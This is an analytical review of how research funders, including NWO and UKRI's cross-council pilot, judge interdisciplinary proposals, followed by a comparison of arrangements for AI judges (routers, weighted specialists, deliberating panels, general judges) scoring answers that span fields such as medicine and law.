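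Equal success rates wouldn't prove that both groups faced the same standard either. Suppose hybrid proposals really were a third of a point worse on average, with the same spread of quality. Funding the top 20% of each group would then set the standard a third of a point lower for hybrid work. If hybrid proposals were better on average, the same policy would set it higher. Each panel's standard depends on how much money it has for the proposals it receives, so a separate panel can be too strict as easily as too lenient.

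A funder can check this by asking the interdisciplinary panel to score a few ordinary proposals that disciplinary panels have already scored, without seeing the earlier results. Consistently higher scores would be a warning sign but not conclusive, because the interdisciplinary panel's reviewers would probably be further from the topic. The medical school experiment suggests that distance alone could raise scores by up to about a point.

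A more serious objection is that a separate panel may isolate hybrid work, because disciplinary panels may feel free to reject anything unusual on the grounds that it belongs elsewhere. Applicants should therefore be able to choose their route, as they could at NWO, and disciplinary panels should have to judge whatever they receive on its merits. Sharing members between the panels would also help keep their standards similar. A separate route is most useful where a funder's records show that its ordinary panels handle hybrid work badly.

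### What to ask reviewers

Changing the criteria is cheaper than changing the panels. Schölvinck and colleagues drew up 12 questions about integration, feasibility and scientific impact, using earlier research and interviews with nine NWO grant-holders. Their questions ask, for example:

- whether the problem needs an interdisciplinary approach, and whether its needs justify the choice of disciplines
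- whether the plan sets aside time and resources for the disciplines to learn from each other
- whether the team has experience of interdisciplinary work and of leading it
- whether the results could change the disciplines that contributed to them.

After the interviews, the team added a question about the applicant's institution to the list, because the grant-holders said that it helped to work in a department used to interdisciplinary research. It removed a question about flexible plans, because the grant-holders had changed direction for reasons unrelated to interdisciplinarity. The team acknowledges that the new question could penalise good researchers in traditional departments, who may already find such work harder to do.

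In 2023 the team invited the 12 members of a 2018 NWO committee to reassess four proposals with these questions, and seven took part. They met online for 90 minutes and spent about 12 minutes on each proposal. They liked having explicit questions, which brought out their different ideas of what interdisciplinary research is, but they found the list of 12 too long. They preferred to use it as a guide to discussion rather than score every item, but they didn't resolve how such a discussion should lead to a funding decision.

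The committee also doubted that some of the questions would draw honest answers. If a form asks how a team will handle conflict, applicants will write what they think the committee wants to hear. Members suggested asking applicants to describe how the collaboration would work, or looking for planned occasions to share knowledge.

The committee members were even warier of numbers. The team gave them the Rao-Stirling diversity of each proposal's references, along with maps of the fields that the applicant had published in and cited. Across all 24 interdisciplinary projects that NWO funded in 2016–2018, the diversity of a proposal's references correlated at 0.75 with that of the resulting publications. The scores also broadly matched the committee's impressions. But members didn't know what counted as a high score, and feared that applicants would choose references to raise their scores. The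 maps also left out books and conference papers, which made them less useful for the humanities.

Schölvinck and colleagues conclude that the questions improved the quality of discussion and decision-making. The design supports the weaker claim that experienced reviewers can use the questions and find them helpful. No second group discussed the same proposals without the questions, and NWO had already funded all four. The session therefore couldn't show whether the questions help a committee tell good hybrid proposals from bad ones or change which proposals win. The team recommends trying the questions in a live competition. Half the panels could use them and half could work as usual, with some proposals going to both groups.

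In the meantime, a funder could choose three or four questions that match the aims of its scheme and discuss them with reviewers beforehand. NWO already holds calibration sessions, in which committee members compare their preliminary scores and understanding of the criteria before the main meeting. Schölvinck and colleagues suggest that a committee could decide for each proposal which criteria should count most. This would suit projects with different aims, but it would also let members who dislike a proposal give the most weight to whichever criterion it fails, so it is safer to fix the weights before anyone reads the proposals.

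## The UK trial of a trained interdisciplinary panel

Between 2023 and 2026, UKRI put several of these ideas into practice. Its Cross Research Council Responsive Mode pilot offered £65 million for projects that crossed the remits of at least two research councils ("responsive mode" means researchers choose their own topics). Projects lasted up to two years and cost between £200,000 and £1.2 million, of which UKRI paid 80%. The pilot produced a detailed record of how trained assessors handle hybrid proposals. Nobody ran the pilot's system and ordinary panels side by side, so we can't tell from this record whether the trained assessors chose better projects than ordinary panels would have.

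Davé and colleagues published the evaluation in June 2026. Technopolis, a consultancy, shared the work with UKRI itself and the Innovation and Research Caucus (IRC), a research group that receives funding from one of UKRI's councils. The UKRI official responsible for the pilot also chaired the evaluation's advisory group. Given these ties, the conclusion that the pilot met all its objectives needs checking against the figures, though the ties are no reason to distrust the figures themselves.

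### The college and its panels

More than 1,300 people applied for about 300 places in a new Interdisciplinary Assessment College, about 230 for panel members and 70 for chairs and observers. UKRI chose people mainly for their experience of interdisciplinary research and trained them before each stage. The training covered what counts as interdisciplinary, how to recognise good examples and how to write feedback. Chairs also practised handling disagreement. The first round used practice cases from a fellowship scheme because the pilot had none of its own yet. The second round used real cases from the first, which members preferred.

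UKRI divided research into five domains: engineering and physical sciences; earth, environment and biological sciences; biomedicine and health; arts and humanities; and social sciences. Each of the ten possible pairs of domains had its own panel, and UKRI split the busiest panels. A proposal that spanned more than two domains went to the panel for the pair that suited it best.

Applicants first submitted a short outline, and UKRI invited the best to submit a full proposal, which went through these steps:

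1. Three "introducing members" read the proposal and compared notes on an online discussion board.
2. They sent the applicant a single agreed set of questions, which reduced the risk of contradictory demands from different fields.
3. After reading the reply, each of the three submitted a score from 1 to 10.
4. At the panel meeting, the three presented their views in turn and then agreed on one score. In the second round, two extra readers joined each discussion.
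5. The panel placed the proposal in one of five quality bands, from A* down to D.
6. Observers known as rovers, who had each watched at least three panels without taking part, reported any differences in how the panels worked.
7. UKRI's project board funded band A* first and then band A. If the money ran out partway through band A, a lottery decided.

With the bands, UKRI didn't have to assume that an 8 from one panel was equal to an 8 from another. Each panel kept its strongest proposals out of the lottery by putting them in A*, which was limited to a few proposals per panel, all with scores of 9 or 10.

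UKRI needed the lottery only in the first round, when band A held 27 proposals and there was money for 18. Some applicants felt the lottery was unfair, but reviewers' scores are noisy enough that a strict ranking of 27 similar proposals would also have depended largely on chance, and a lottery at least makes the role of chance explicit.

### Two rounds of proposals

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
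| Outlines submitted | 979 | 576 |
| Outlines assessed | 899 | 535 |
| Invitations to submit a full proposal | 175 | 100 |
| Full proposals assessed | 170 | 98 |
| Awards | 36 | 32 |
| Awards per outline assessed | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Awards per full proposal assessed | 21% | 33% |

The second round looks more generous partly because universities had already rejected many proposals. After the rush of outlines in the first round, UKRI reduced its workload by limiting how many each university could submit. This didn't improve a researcher's chances. Researchers entered 1,060 proposals in their universities' internal competitions, and 32 of these (3.0%) eventually won, compared with 3.7% of the outlines submitted in the first round.

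It also gave universities a say in which interdisciplinary proposals reached the trained assessors. Some applicants worried that universities would choose safe projects, and some college members found the second round's proposals less adventurous. UKRI's analysis found no major effect on the mix of proposals.

UKRI also adjusted the results of the outline stage. In the first round it invited full proposals for 44 outlines in band B, a quarter of all invitations. It chose 33 of these to even out success rates between panels and 11 to balance results across regions and legally protected groups. In the second round it did the same for 21 outlines, a fifth of all invitations. Similar success rates across panels at this stage are therefore not evidence that the panels applied the same standard.

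### From separate scores to a full discussion

In the first round, introducing members never met to discuss the outlines. Each gave one score for interdisciplinarity and another for "advancement, novelty and timeliness". Groups of three chairs and deputy chairs then settled the cases where scores diverged, without the members who had given those scores.

It was hard to turn two scores into one band, and chairs and rovers noticed that the comments didn't always justify the interdisciplinarity score. The IRC also found that proposals with more collaborators and a wider range of organisations scored higher on interdisciplinarity. Assessors may have taken a varied team as evidence of integrated research, although Bromham's team had found that the number of investigators is a poor indicator of a proposal's breadth. The pattern disappeared in later stages, perhaps because of better training or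 because it had been a fluke.

For the second round, UKRI replaced the two scores with one, based on four equally weighted criteria: fit to the scheme, vision, approach and the team's ability to deliver. It removed 148 outlines with consistently low scores, and full panels discussed the other 387. Some members worried that a single score could hide weak integration. A funder could avoid this by keeping the separate scores and discussing them.

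The pilot can't show which of these changes helped, because UKRI introduced the single score, the panel meetings, better guidance, new training cases and the cap on submissions at the same time. The people best placed to compare the two systems were lukewarm. Of 15 chairs and deputy chairs who answered a survey, 53% agreed that the new meetings were better at identifying strong proposals, as did 38% of 13 rovers. Most of the others were neutral.

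### How far the trained assessors agreed

In the first round, interdisciplinarity scores varied more than novelty scores in 11 of the 13 panels. Davé and colleagues suggest that assessors found interdisciplinarity harder to judge. But the comparison uses one combined score per proposal, so the wider spread could mean that the proposals differed more in how interdisciplinary they were than in how novel they were.

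In the technical annexes to *Evaluation of the Cross-Research Council Responsive Mode (CRCRM) Pilot Scheme*, Davé, Martin and colleagues (2026) measured agreement more directly by calculating the intraclass correlation for each panel, as Mutz and colleagues did. It was higher for interdisciplinarity than for novelty in 9 of the 13 panels, so if anything assessors agreed slightly more about interdisciplinarity. The averages below count each panel equally.

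| Stage | Panels | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 outlines, interdisciplinarity | 13 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Round 1 outlines, novelty | 13 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Round 1 full proposals | 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Round 2 outlines | 17 | −0.22 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| Round 2 full proposals | 10 | −0.14 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

The trained panel's agreement on the first-round outlines was no better than the 0.26 that Mutz and colleagues found at the Austrian Science Fund, where reviewers had no such training. The outlines were short, though, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

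Agreement on the second-round outlines was negative in 10 of 17 panels, meaning that assessors agreed less than chance would predict. This is poor evidence against the training, because UKRI had already removed the 148 outlines that assessors agreed were weak. It does suggest that the initial scores gave the panels almost no shared ranking of the remaining 387. Which ones advanced must have depended heavily on the discussion.

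Agreement was much higher for full proposals. These gave assessors more information, but the three introducing members had also discussed each proposal online and read the same reply before scoring it. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from deference to whoever knew the topic best. A Technopolis observer saw the member with the most relevant expertise influence the outcome in a couple of panels, while IRC observers found that such experts didn't necessarily dominate.

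### Tougher assessors and the hardest criterion

Assessors with experience of both STEM councils (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and arts or social science councils gave lower scores in both rounds than those with experience of only one side. Assessors linked to more councils also gave lower scores. Davé and colleagues suggest that people with experience of both sides are harder to persuade that a project is truly integrated. This would fit the medical school experiment, in which reviewers closer to a topic were harsher, because an assessor who knows both sides of a proposal is close to its whole topic.

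However, UKRI matched assessors to proposals by expertise, so the broader assessors may have received weaker proposals. Comparing the scores different assessors gave the same proposal would help settle this. If the broader assessors really are tougher, a funder should spread them evenly across proposals, as with close and distant reviewers, rather than avoid them.

Reciprocal benefit, the requirement that each discipline gain something lasting, was the hardest of the three marks of interdisciplinary work to demonstrate and to judge. Panels often gave applicants the benefit of the doubt, and a project usually scored fairly high if at least two disciplines could reasonably expect to gain. A project with four disciplines could do well even if two of them only supplied tools. A funder that uses this criterion should decide in advance how many disciplines must benefit.

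After panels had scored the full proposals in the second round, deputy chairs rated each one low, medium or high on several aspects of interdisciplinarity. Of the proposals rated high for integration, 72% won funding, compared with 66% of those rated high for reciprocal benefit and 56% of those rated high for co-creation. Overall, 33% of full proposals won funding. The deputy chairs already knew the panels' scores, which may have influenced their ratings.

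Integrating disciplines wasn't enough on its own to win funding. At the outline stage of the second round, panels described 96 proposals as a clear fit to the scheme, but 38 of these went no further. For 37 of the 38, the feedback included concerns about the proposed approach.

### Measuring integration from text

To measure integration rather than breadth, the IRC developed Signals of Interdisciplinary Focus in Text (SIFT). According to Nelles, Papazoglou and Tuckerman (2026), in *Cross research council responsive mode pilot scheme evaluation final report*, it looks for language about integrating ideas and teams, reciprocal benefits and the difficulties of working across fields. It was built and applied as follows:

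1. Two readers chose 95 sentences from 19 full proposals and labelled each as a low, medium or high sign of interdisciplinarity.
2. A program compared every sentence in the other documents with these examples and gave it a similarity score from 0 to 1.
3. The program kept the most similar 5% of sentences and gave each one points according to the label of the example it resembled.
4. It added up each document's points and divided by the maximum possible for a document with that many sentences.

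Suppose low, medium and high matches earn 1, 2 and 3 points. A 200-sentence proposal with six high matches and four medium ones gets 26 points out of a possible 600, or 0.043. A 100-sentence proposal with the same ten matches would score 0.087. SIFT doesn't use generative AI, which Nelles and colleagues count as an advantage for data protection and for explaining the scores.

SIFT's accuracy is modest. The IRC asked two readers to rate 20 other proposals as low, medium or high, and they agreed well (a kappa of 0.754). SIFT matched their ratings with F1 scores of 0.6 and 0.455, where 1 is perfect and random guessing among three equally common categories would give about 0.33. Since the readers mostly agreed, human disagreement can't explain most of SIFT's errors. Its typical error was to rate a proposal high when a reader rated it medium, because its sentences had the right content but didn't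 convince the reader. SIFT can also miss a good argument that builds over several sentences.

Applicants could therefore raise their SIFT scores by learning the right phrases. Before the second round, UKRI gave them much fuller guidance on integration, co-creation and reciprocal benefit, and scores rose sharply. The projects may have become more integrated or may just have been better described. The same doubt applies to Davé and colleagues' claim in the summary report that the pilot's grants scored 1.5 times as high as a random sample of UKRI grants. The pilot's applicants had to argue that their work was interdisciplinary, and most other grant-holders didn't.

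The summary report also says that funded proposals were more likely than unfunded ones to be interdisciplinary, according to SIFT. But in the first round, the lottery alone determined which 18 of the 27 band A proposals won, and the winners still had a higher average SIFT score than the losers. That gap must be due to luck, so similar gaps between other small groups may be too. Band C proposals also generally outscored band B proposals on SIFT.

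SIFT looks more useful for screening. In the random sample of UKRI grants, those with high scores came from schemes specifically for interdisciplinary work. As the IRC suggests, a funder could use SIFT to flag proposals in an ordinary competition that might need different assessors.

### Breadth compared with other schemes

Technopolis also compared the pilot with three earlier UKRI programmes using the Herfindahl index, which is lower for broader work. The field codes weren't consistent across the schemes, so Technopolis found the 50 published works most similar to each project's title and summary and used the fields of those works instead. The last column below gives the number of equally represented fields that would produce the same index.

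| Group | Projects | Mean Herfindahl | Equivalent fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot outlines, round 1 | 950 | 0.343 | 2.9 |
| Pilot outlines, round 2 | 576 | 0.312 | 3.2 |
| Pilot awards, round 1 | 35 | 0.309 | 3.2 |
| Pilot awards, round 2 | 32 | 0.292 | 3.4 |
| Global Challenges Research Fund | 1,018 | 0.390 | 2.6 |
| Ordinary cross-council grants | 51 | 0.435 | 2.3 |
| Physics of Life | 25 | 0.300 | 3.3 |

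The pilot's awards were broader on average than those of the first two comparison programmes, but about as broad as those of Physics of Life, which funded only combinations of physics with biology or biomedicine. The Global Challenges fund supplied 93% of the comparison projects, so the claim that the pilot was more interdisciplinary than other UKRI schemes mainly compares it with that one fund.

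Part of the difference comes from subject matter. When Technopolis compared each outline with the ten most similar projects from the other programmes, the gap in the index shrank from 0.048 to 0.016 in the first round and from 0.078 to 0.044 in the second. For awards, the gap was 0.07 in both rounds. Some of the remaining gap may come from the pilot's eligibility rule, which required every project to span at least two councils.

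Davé and colleagues also suggest that the assessors picked out the most interdisciplinary proposals, because awards had a lower average index than outlines. The differences were 0.034 and 0.020. The index has a standard deviation of about 0.18 across projects, so an average over 35 awards has a standard error of about 0.03. Chance could easily produce differences this large.

### Whether discussion improved decisions

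Agreed scores spread more widely than the averages of the three introducing members' scores. Davé and colleagues take this as evidence that discussion helped panels to tell proposals apart. But averaging narrows the spread of scores by cancelling out some of the noise. If real differences between proposals have a standard deviation of T and each assessor's independent error has a standard deviation of e, then

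spread of single scores = √(T² + e²)

spread of averages of three = √(T² + e²/3)

With T = 1 and e = 1.5, a panel that adopted one assessor's score and ignored the other two would have a spread of 1.80, compared with 1.32 for a panel that averaged all three. Its scores would also be less accurate, with a correlation with true quality of 0.55 rather than 0.76. The wider spread in the pilot could therefore come from better judgement or from panels following one confident member.

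A better test would have two panels discuss the same proposals separately, then check whether their agreed scores match more closely than their averages did. UKRI ran parallel panels for several pairs of domains, so it could have sent a few proposals to two of them at little extra cost.

The pilot also lacked a comparison with UKRI's usual process, because no proposal went through both. Comments from the councils indicate, perhaps correctly, that several of the winners would not have won through the normal routes. UKRI could get some evidence by checking its records to see how many of the rejected proposals later won ordinary grants.

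In the summary report, Davé and colleagues justify discussion partly by saying that scores typically diverge more on interdisciplinary panels than on single-discipline ones. The pilot had no single-discipline panels for comparison, and Seeber's much larger study of European proposals found no clear sign of extra disagreement.

Much of the remaining evidence consists of participants' opinions, which were mostly favourable but can't show whether the panels chose the right projects. Technopolis interviewed 22 applicants, 16 of whom had won grants, although fewer than one outline in 20 led to an award. The applicant surveys were less skewed towards winners because UKRI ran them before announcing the results, but this also meant respondents couldn't judge the decisions. In the first survey, only 45% agreed that the scheme would assess interdisciplinary research fairly. Among 63 college members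 who answered at the end of the second round, 92% agreed, but they were judging a process they had helped to run.

### Arts and social science proposals

Projects that combined the arts and humanities with the social sciences won only three of the pilot's 68 awards, while purely STEM projects won 31, according to the evaluation's tables of awards by panel. One of the evaluation's summaries gives these figures as one and 21, but the tables are the better source because their counts add up to 68.

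| Type of panel | Outlines assessed | Awards | Awards per outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two STEM domains | 667 | 31 | 4.6% |
| Arts and humanities with social sciences | 103 | 3 | 2.9% |
| One STEM domain and one other | 664 | 34 | 5.1% |

Three awards are too few to show that the arts and social science panel was harsher. At the pilot's overall success rate of 4.7%, the panel's 103 outlines would have produced about five awards on average, and three or fewer about 28% of the time by chance. The results are compatible with a true success rate for the panel of about 0.6% to 8%.

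There were few awards mainly because there were few proposals. The rule that projects must span two councils probably contributed. Five STEM councils cover an average of seven disciplines each, while the two councils for the arts and social sciences cover 19 each. A project joining chemistry to atmospheric science could therefore qualify, while one joining music to literature could not, because both belong to the same council, even though those two fields may be further apart. Any definition of hybrid work based on the boundaries between departments or panels will have the same problem.

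### Following the funded projects

UKRI will not continue the pilot in its current form, but it has set up a group to consider which parts to use elsewhere. Some of the funded projects could run until 2028. RAND Europe's *Understanding the optimal conditions and approaches for successful interdisciplinary research* describes a three-year study of how the project teams work together. The researchers are interviewing members of 12 first-round projects, mapping how their collaborations develop and observing some teams at work. They will also survey the second-round projects.

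The study could test one part of the panels' judgement by checking whether the projects they considered well integrated turn out that way. The second-round survey is the best opportunity, because only second-round proposals have the deputy chairs' ratings for integration, reciprocal benefit and co-creation. The researchers could see whether teams with high ratings report more integration than the others. They will have no such reports for the rejected proposals, so they can't find out whether the panels turned down better ones.

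## How specialist and routed AI judges treat hybrid answers

Operators of AI judges, much like funders, must choose between one judge for the whole answer and several judges for its parts. No published study seems to compare these arrangements on answers whose parts affect each other. The closest experiment tested models that answer questions rather than models that judge answers. Everything else must be inferred from studies of ordinary judging, which on balance favour a strong general judge that reads the whole answer.

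### Four ways to arrange the judges

Suppose an AI model tells the driver with epilepsy how to reduce the medication safely, then states the driving rules for someone whose treatment is stable. Each half is right on its own, but the driver's treatment is about to change, so those rules may no longer apply.

The simplest design is one general judge with a rubric. The operator writes criteria for the medical half, the legal half and the connection between them. The judge reads the question, the whole answer and the criteria, then marks each criterion, and software adds up the points. The judge has all the text it needs to catch the error, so whether it does depends on its knowledge of both fields and on whether the rubric covers the connection.

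Another design uses a router to pick one specialist. *ScoutRoute* (2026) describes a router that chooses which model should answer a question, and an operator could choose a judge in the same way:

1. A simple classifier predicts one domain from the words in the question.
2. In specialist domains, the router estimates how competent the designated specialist and its rivals would be on this question.
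3. It switches to the best rival only if P_g − P_s > δ, where P_s is the specialist's competence score, P_g is the highest competing score and δ is a threshold.
4. Only the selected model runs.

If the medical specialist scores 0.70 and the legal specialist scores 0.75, the router keeps the medical specialist when the threshold is 0.10 and switches to the legal specialist when it is 0.02. It doesn't use both specialists at any threshold.

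A weighted mixture does call both. Each specialist gives a score s_i, and the final score is

S = Σ w_i s_i

where the weights w_i add up to 1. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses a version of this to score sequences of actions rather than text, with a small network that sets the weights according to context. If both specialists give the epilepsy answer 9, because each half is right on its own, the mixture is 9 whatever the weights. If the legal specialist notices the problem and gives 3, the result depends on the weights. With the router's earlier figures of 0.55 for medical and 0.45 for legal, the score is 6.3. When the driver adds a page of medical history and the weights become 0.92 and 0.08, the same answer scores 8.5. Such weights reflect how much of the text concerns each field, which has little to do with how much harm a mistake could cause.

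The fourth design is a panel that deliberates. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, use this procedure to compare two answers:

1. Several judges independently write an assessment, a verdict and a confidence rating.
2. If they disagree, they read each other's assessments and may revise their own.
3. If they still disagree after a set number of rounds, a final judge reads the discussion and decides.

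In one example, judges compare two answers to the question of how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if five shirts take four hours. Both answers are 16 hours. One judge prefers the clearer answer, but another points out that the shirts all dry at the same time, so both answers are wrong. The final judge adopts that reasoning and declares a tie. Judging a hybrid answer requires this kind of exchange, so that judges can use each other's knowledge. However, a tie doesn't show that both answers are wrong, so an operator who wants to block bad answers also needs a pass mark.

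### Single-label routing in the J-Zero prompt

Routing can also happen inside a single judge. J-Zero is a method for training models on tasks and answers that the models generate themselves. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.8 to check whether the answers they had labelled as better really were. J-Zero's own trained judge is a different model and doesn't use this prompt.

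Under the prompt, the judge must put each question in one of six domains (math, code, explain, advice, writing or other) and then apply that domain's main criteria. For "explain", factual accuracy comes first. For "advice", the criteria are usefulness, fit to the person's situation, practical steps and sound judgment. The judge must pick a winner and give a reason in one short sentence.

The epilepsy question could be classed as "explain" or "advice". Suppose one answer offers a detailed plan based on the wrong driving rules, and another gives the right rules but a vaguer plan. A judge could prefer the first under "advice" and the second under "explain". The prompt leaves the judge to decide whether sound judgment includes accuracy. Because the domains are types of task, the prompt contains no instruction to check the medicine, the law or the connection between them.

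One of J-Zero's own tasks has the same problem. The task is to plan how to build an office monitoring system that tracks occupancy, noise, air quality and energy use, and to describe how the system will handle personal data under GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It could fit "advice", "writing" or "code", but none of their criteria specifically covers whether the design suits the privacy rules. J-Zero also splits the task into five parts, with GDPR last, after the team has developed and tested the system. A team that followed this order might have to redesign features it had already tested. The prompt for recombining the parts includes an instruction to integrate them and resolve contradictions, but the judge's prompt does not.

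The loss is probably smaller than with a router that calls a separate specialist, because Opus 4.8 still reads the whole question and both answers. Chu and colleagues didn't test the prompt without its classification step, so the loss from that step is unknown. A simple fix would be to let the judge name several domains, apply the criteria for each, and add a criterion for how the parts fit together.

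### What happened on mixed prompts

In *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing single-label routing on hybrid input. They trained five specialists as add-ons to one small language model and compared a router that chose one specialist for the whole prompt with a router that could switch specialists at every token (a word or part of a word).

On prompts from a single domain, the whole-prompt router identified the domain correctly 99.7% of the time, and its system scored 72.8%, slightly higher than the other system's 72.1%. The team then built prompts that each contained one maths problem and one yes-or-no reading question.

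| Router | Maths part | Reading part | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist for the whole prompt | 61.6% | 63.9% | 62.7% |
| A specialist for each token | 59.0% | 73.0% | 66.0% |

Choosing one specialist lowered the score on the reading part by nine points. An operator who tested only single-domain prompts would have seen almost no routing errors and might have chosen the router that did worse on mixed prompts.

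The more flexible system also did worse on mixed prompts. Its maths score fell by about 15 points from 73.6% on separate questions, and its reading score fell by about 10 points from 83.1%. Some of that loss may come from having to give two answers in a fixed format, and the team hadn't trained either system on mixed prompts.

The two questions in each prompt were unrelated, so the experiment resembles multidisciplinary work and can't measure integration errors. It also tested answering rather than judging. A judge may not need to solve a problem to recognise a bad answer, though it would probably also do worse on the half outside its specialism.

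### Specialists outside their specialism

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (March 2026), Biskupski and Kleber compared five specialised judges with Qwen2.5 7B, a small general model. The five specialised in judging or filtering, not in a field such as medicine. Four were safety filters, and the fifth, Prometheus 2, was trained to judge against criteria supplied by the user. The test had 534 items in eight categories, including illegal activity and harm to a brand's reputation, and one person supplied the correct labels.

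All five specialist judges did worse on average than the general model. The two versions of ShieldGemma did about as well as random guessing, although the larger one was almost four times the size of the general model. Prometheus 2 won in only one category. Granite Guardian, the best of the five, beat the general model in four of the six categories within its intended use.

The test was somewhat unfair to these models, because the filters can't follow new instructions and Prometheus 2 may have done poorly with a yes-or-no format that its training didn't cover. But hybrid answers also call for unfamiliar criteria. A medical or legal judge wouldn't usually have to check whether a driving rule still applies after a change of medication, and a specialist that handles new criteria poorly may miss it.

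Training a model in a subject doesn't reliably improve its performance there. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medically trained version of Llama 3.1 8B did worse on medical jargon than its general counterpart and was more overconfident. But in *ECG-LLM* (2025), extra training on electrocardiography helped a model of the same size answer about 50 more of 417 questions. Giving the original model relevant documents worked about as well. If this also holds for judging, an operator could give a general judge the clinical guideline and the driving rules instead of training two specialists.

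In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 studies and found that 43 used judges without medical specialisation. General judges are therefore common in healthcare research, but this isn't evidence that they work better. Only two of the studies tested for bias across medical specialties, so there is little evidence even about answers that combine specialties within medicine, such as cardiology and psychiatry.

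In the review, these judges' agreement with human experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation but from 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. The lower figures partly reflect disagreement among doctors. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, models agreed with doctors at 0.57 to 0.71, while doctors agreed with each other at 0.57 to 0.73.

### Agreement depends on judge, prompt and domain

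A judge's record in one domain may not predict its reliability in another. Liu, Wu and Fang audited GPT-4o-mini as a judge of whether database queries match the questions people asked (*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, September 2026). Its agreement with human labels was barely above chance on 234 cases that included many disputed ones, with a kappa of 0.04, compared with 0.42 on 200 random cases.

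Much of the trouble came from the prompt, which included a preview of each query's results. GPT-4o-mini often rejected good queries because the preview contained unfamiliar but legitimate codes. Removing the preview raised kappa on the disputed set from 0.04 to 0.37. Replacing the model with Qwen3.6-27B raised it to 0.72 at a quarter of the price.

When the team moved from customer data to a financial database, the share of good queries wrongly rejected also rose, from 1.6% to 7.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 4.7% to 17.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. Liu and colleagues conclude that agreement with humans depends on the judge, the prompt and the domain together. An operator should therefore treat hybrid answers as a new domain, even if separate tests have shown that the judge is reliable in medicine and in law.

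Judges can also err in opposite directions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. It gave inflated scores and missed many weaknesses that the examining committee found, even though it had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. The judge in *ECG-LLM* was too strict. In a sample of its verdicts, a human expert confirmed every answer it had marked correct, but also accepted nearly half of those it had marked wrong. If an evaluator combined two such judges to mark an answer spanning law and medicine, it might overlook flaws in the legal part while penalising sound medical work.

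The difference between exact facts and broader judgement may matter more than the difference between fields. *JADE* (2026) tested a judge that applies general principles for each domain on 214 research tasks in 10 domains. The judge's scores matched experts' scores well in law, history and environmental topics but less well in medicine, where some criteria required exact doses or guideline categories. The law in the epilepsy question also depends on exact facts, such as how long a driver must go without a seizure. A reference document is a better basis for checking such facts than a judge's general legal knowledge.

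### When another judge helps

Liu and colleagues also tested a rule that accepts a verdict automatically only when every judge agrees, and sends the other cases to a person. Three strong judges agreed on 89.7% of the 234 cases. Adding GPT-4o-mini as a fourth judge cut agreement to 29%, which would leave people about 166 cases to check instead of 24. Kappa on the automatically accepted cases rose from 0.79 to 0.83, a difference well within the margin of error.

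A specialist that judges every answer could do similar damage. A legal judge may be excellent on driving law but poor at judging purely medical answers, and its mistaken objections would send many sound answers to human reviewers. The operator should use it only for answers that involve law.

Liu and colleagues suggest counting how often each of two judges is right when they disagree, before deciding whether to add the second. GPT-5.4-mini was right in 142 of its 154 disagreements with GPT-4o-mini, so the weaker model mainly added errors. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen split their 19 disagreements 12 to 7, which suggests that the cases were hard and a second opinion could help.

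This count could mislead an operator about hybrid answers because it treats every error alike. A legal judge that is right in only 12 of 154 disagreements might still be worth consulting if those 12 answers are the only ones that would lead someone to drive illegally. The operator should run the check separately on hybrid answers and consider how serious the errors are.

Discussion can let a panel use knowledge that only one judge has. Qian and colleagues trained a single model with 14 billion parameters to write out a panel discussion. At one stage, training on discussions gave 83.8% accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small differences in content, compared with 78.6% for training on independent votes. On RewardBench, another test of judges, the gap was one point. A real panel of several large models scored 94.5% on RewardBench, compared with 91.3% for the finished single model,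 but took about twice as long. Neither test was designed for hybrid answers.

A panel of specialists could also lead a judge to abandon a correct verdict. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) reports that when models could revise an answer after seeing disagreement labelled as an expert's, accuracy across five models fell from 87.3% to 79.3% in medicine and from 85.9% to 77.0% in law. Four other models, tested on a smaller set, lost about three points in medicine and five in law. On questions in the benchmark's high-confidence tier, 71% of the reversals went from right to wrong. The size of such losses must depend on how often the supposed expert is right, but a medical judge could plausibly drop a valid objection because a "legal expert" disagreed. Operators can reduce this risk by leaving expert titles out of the discussion and keeping each judge's first verdict.

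Having one judge review its own verdicts isn't a substitute for a panel. When Biskupski and Kleber tried this, nearly every combination of model and prompt performed worse. The losses were small for the stronger models, but the reviews still took extra compute.

### Adapting a judge with a few hundred labels

Qian and colleagues also found that judges' accuracy varied widely between benchmarks. Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained to judge, scored 90.5% on RewardBench but 65.8% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. ArmoRM, which mixes the outputs of several experts, scored 88.4% on RewardBench and 55.8% on JudgeBench. On both benchmarks, judges pick the better of two answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

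One remedy is to adapt the judge to each new kind of task. The operator collects a small set of answers with known verdicts, has a panel discuss them, and trains an add-on to the judge on 200 to 500 of the discussions. This raised accuracy by 1.1 to 3.5 points on four benchmarks.

An operator could train a judge on hybrid answers in the same way, but keeping only the discussions that reach the correct verdict, as Qian and colleagues do, would cause trouble. If a panel usually misses integration errors, most examples of them would drop out of the training set, and the judge would learn mainly from easy hybrid answers. People who know both fields should write the assessments for the cases the panel gets wrong.

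### Benchmarks and AI reviewers

The evidence is missing partly because benchmarks tend to keep fields separate. *PRBench* covers law and finance, but as two separate benchmarks. *ProfBench* (2025) has 80 tasks, with 20 each in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes recent professional benchmarks that each cover one field: Chinese legal tasks, financial research, cancer patients' questions and EU court judgments. *Xpertbench* (2026) criticises such benchmarks for failing to measure "cross-domain synthesis". A judge could do well on all of them without comparing medical advice with a legal rule.

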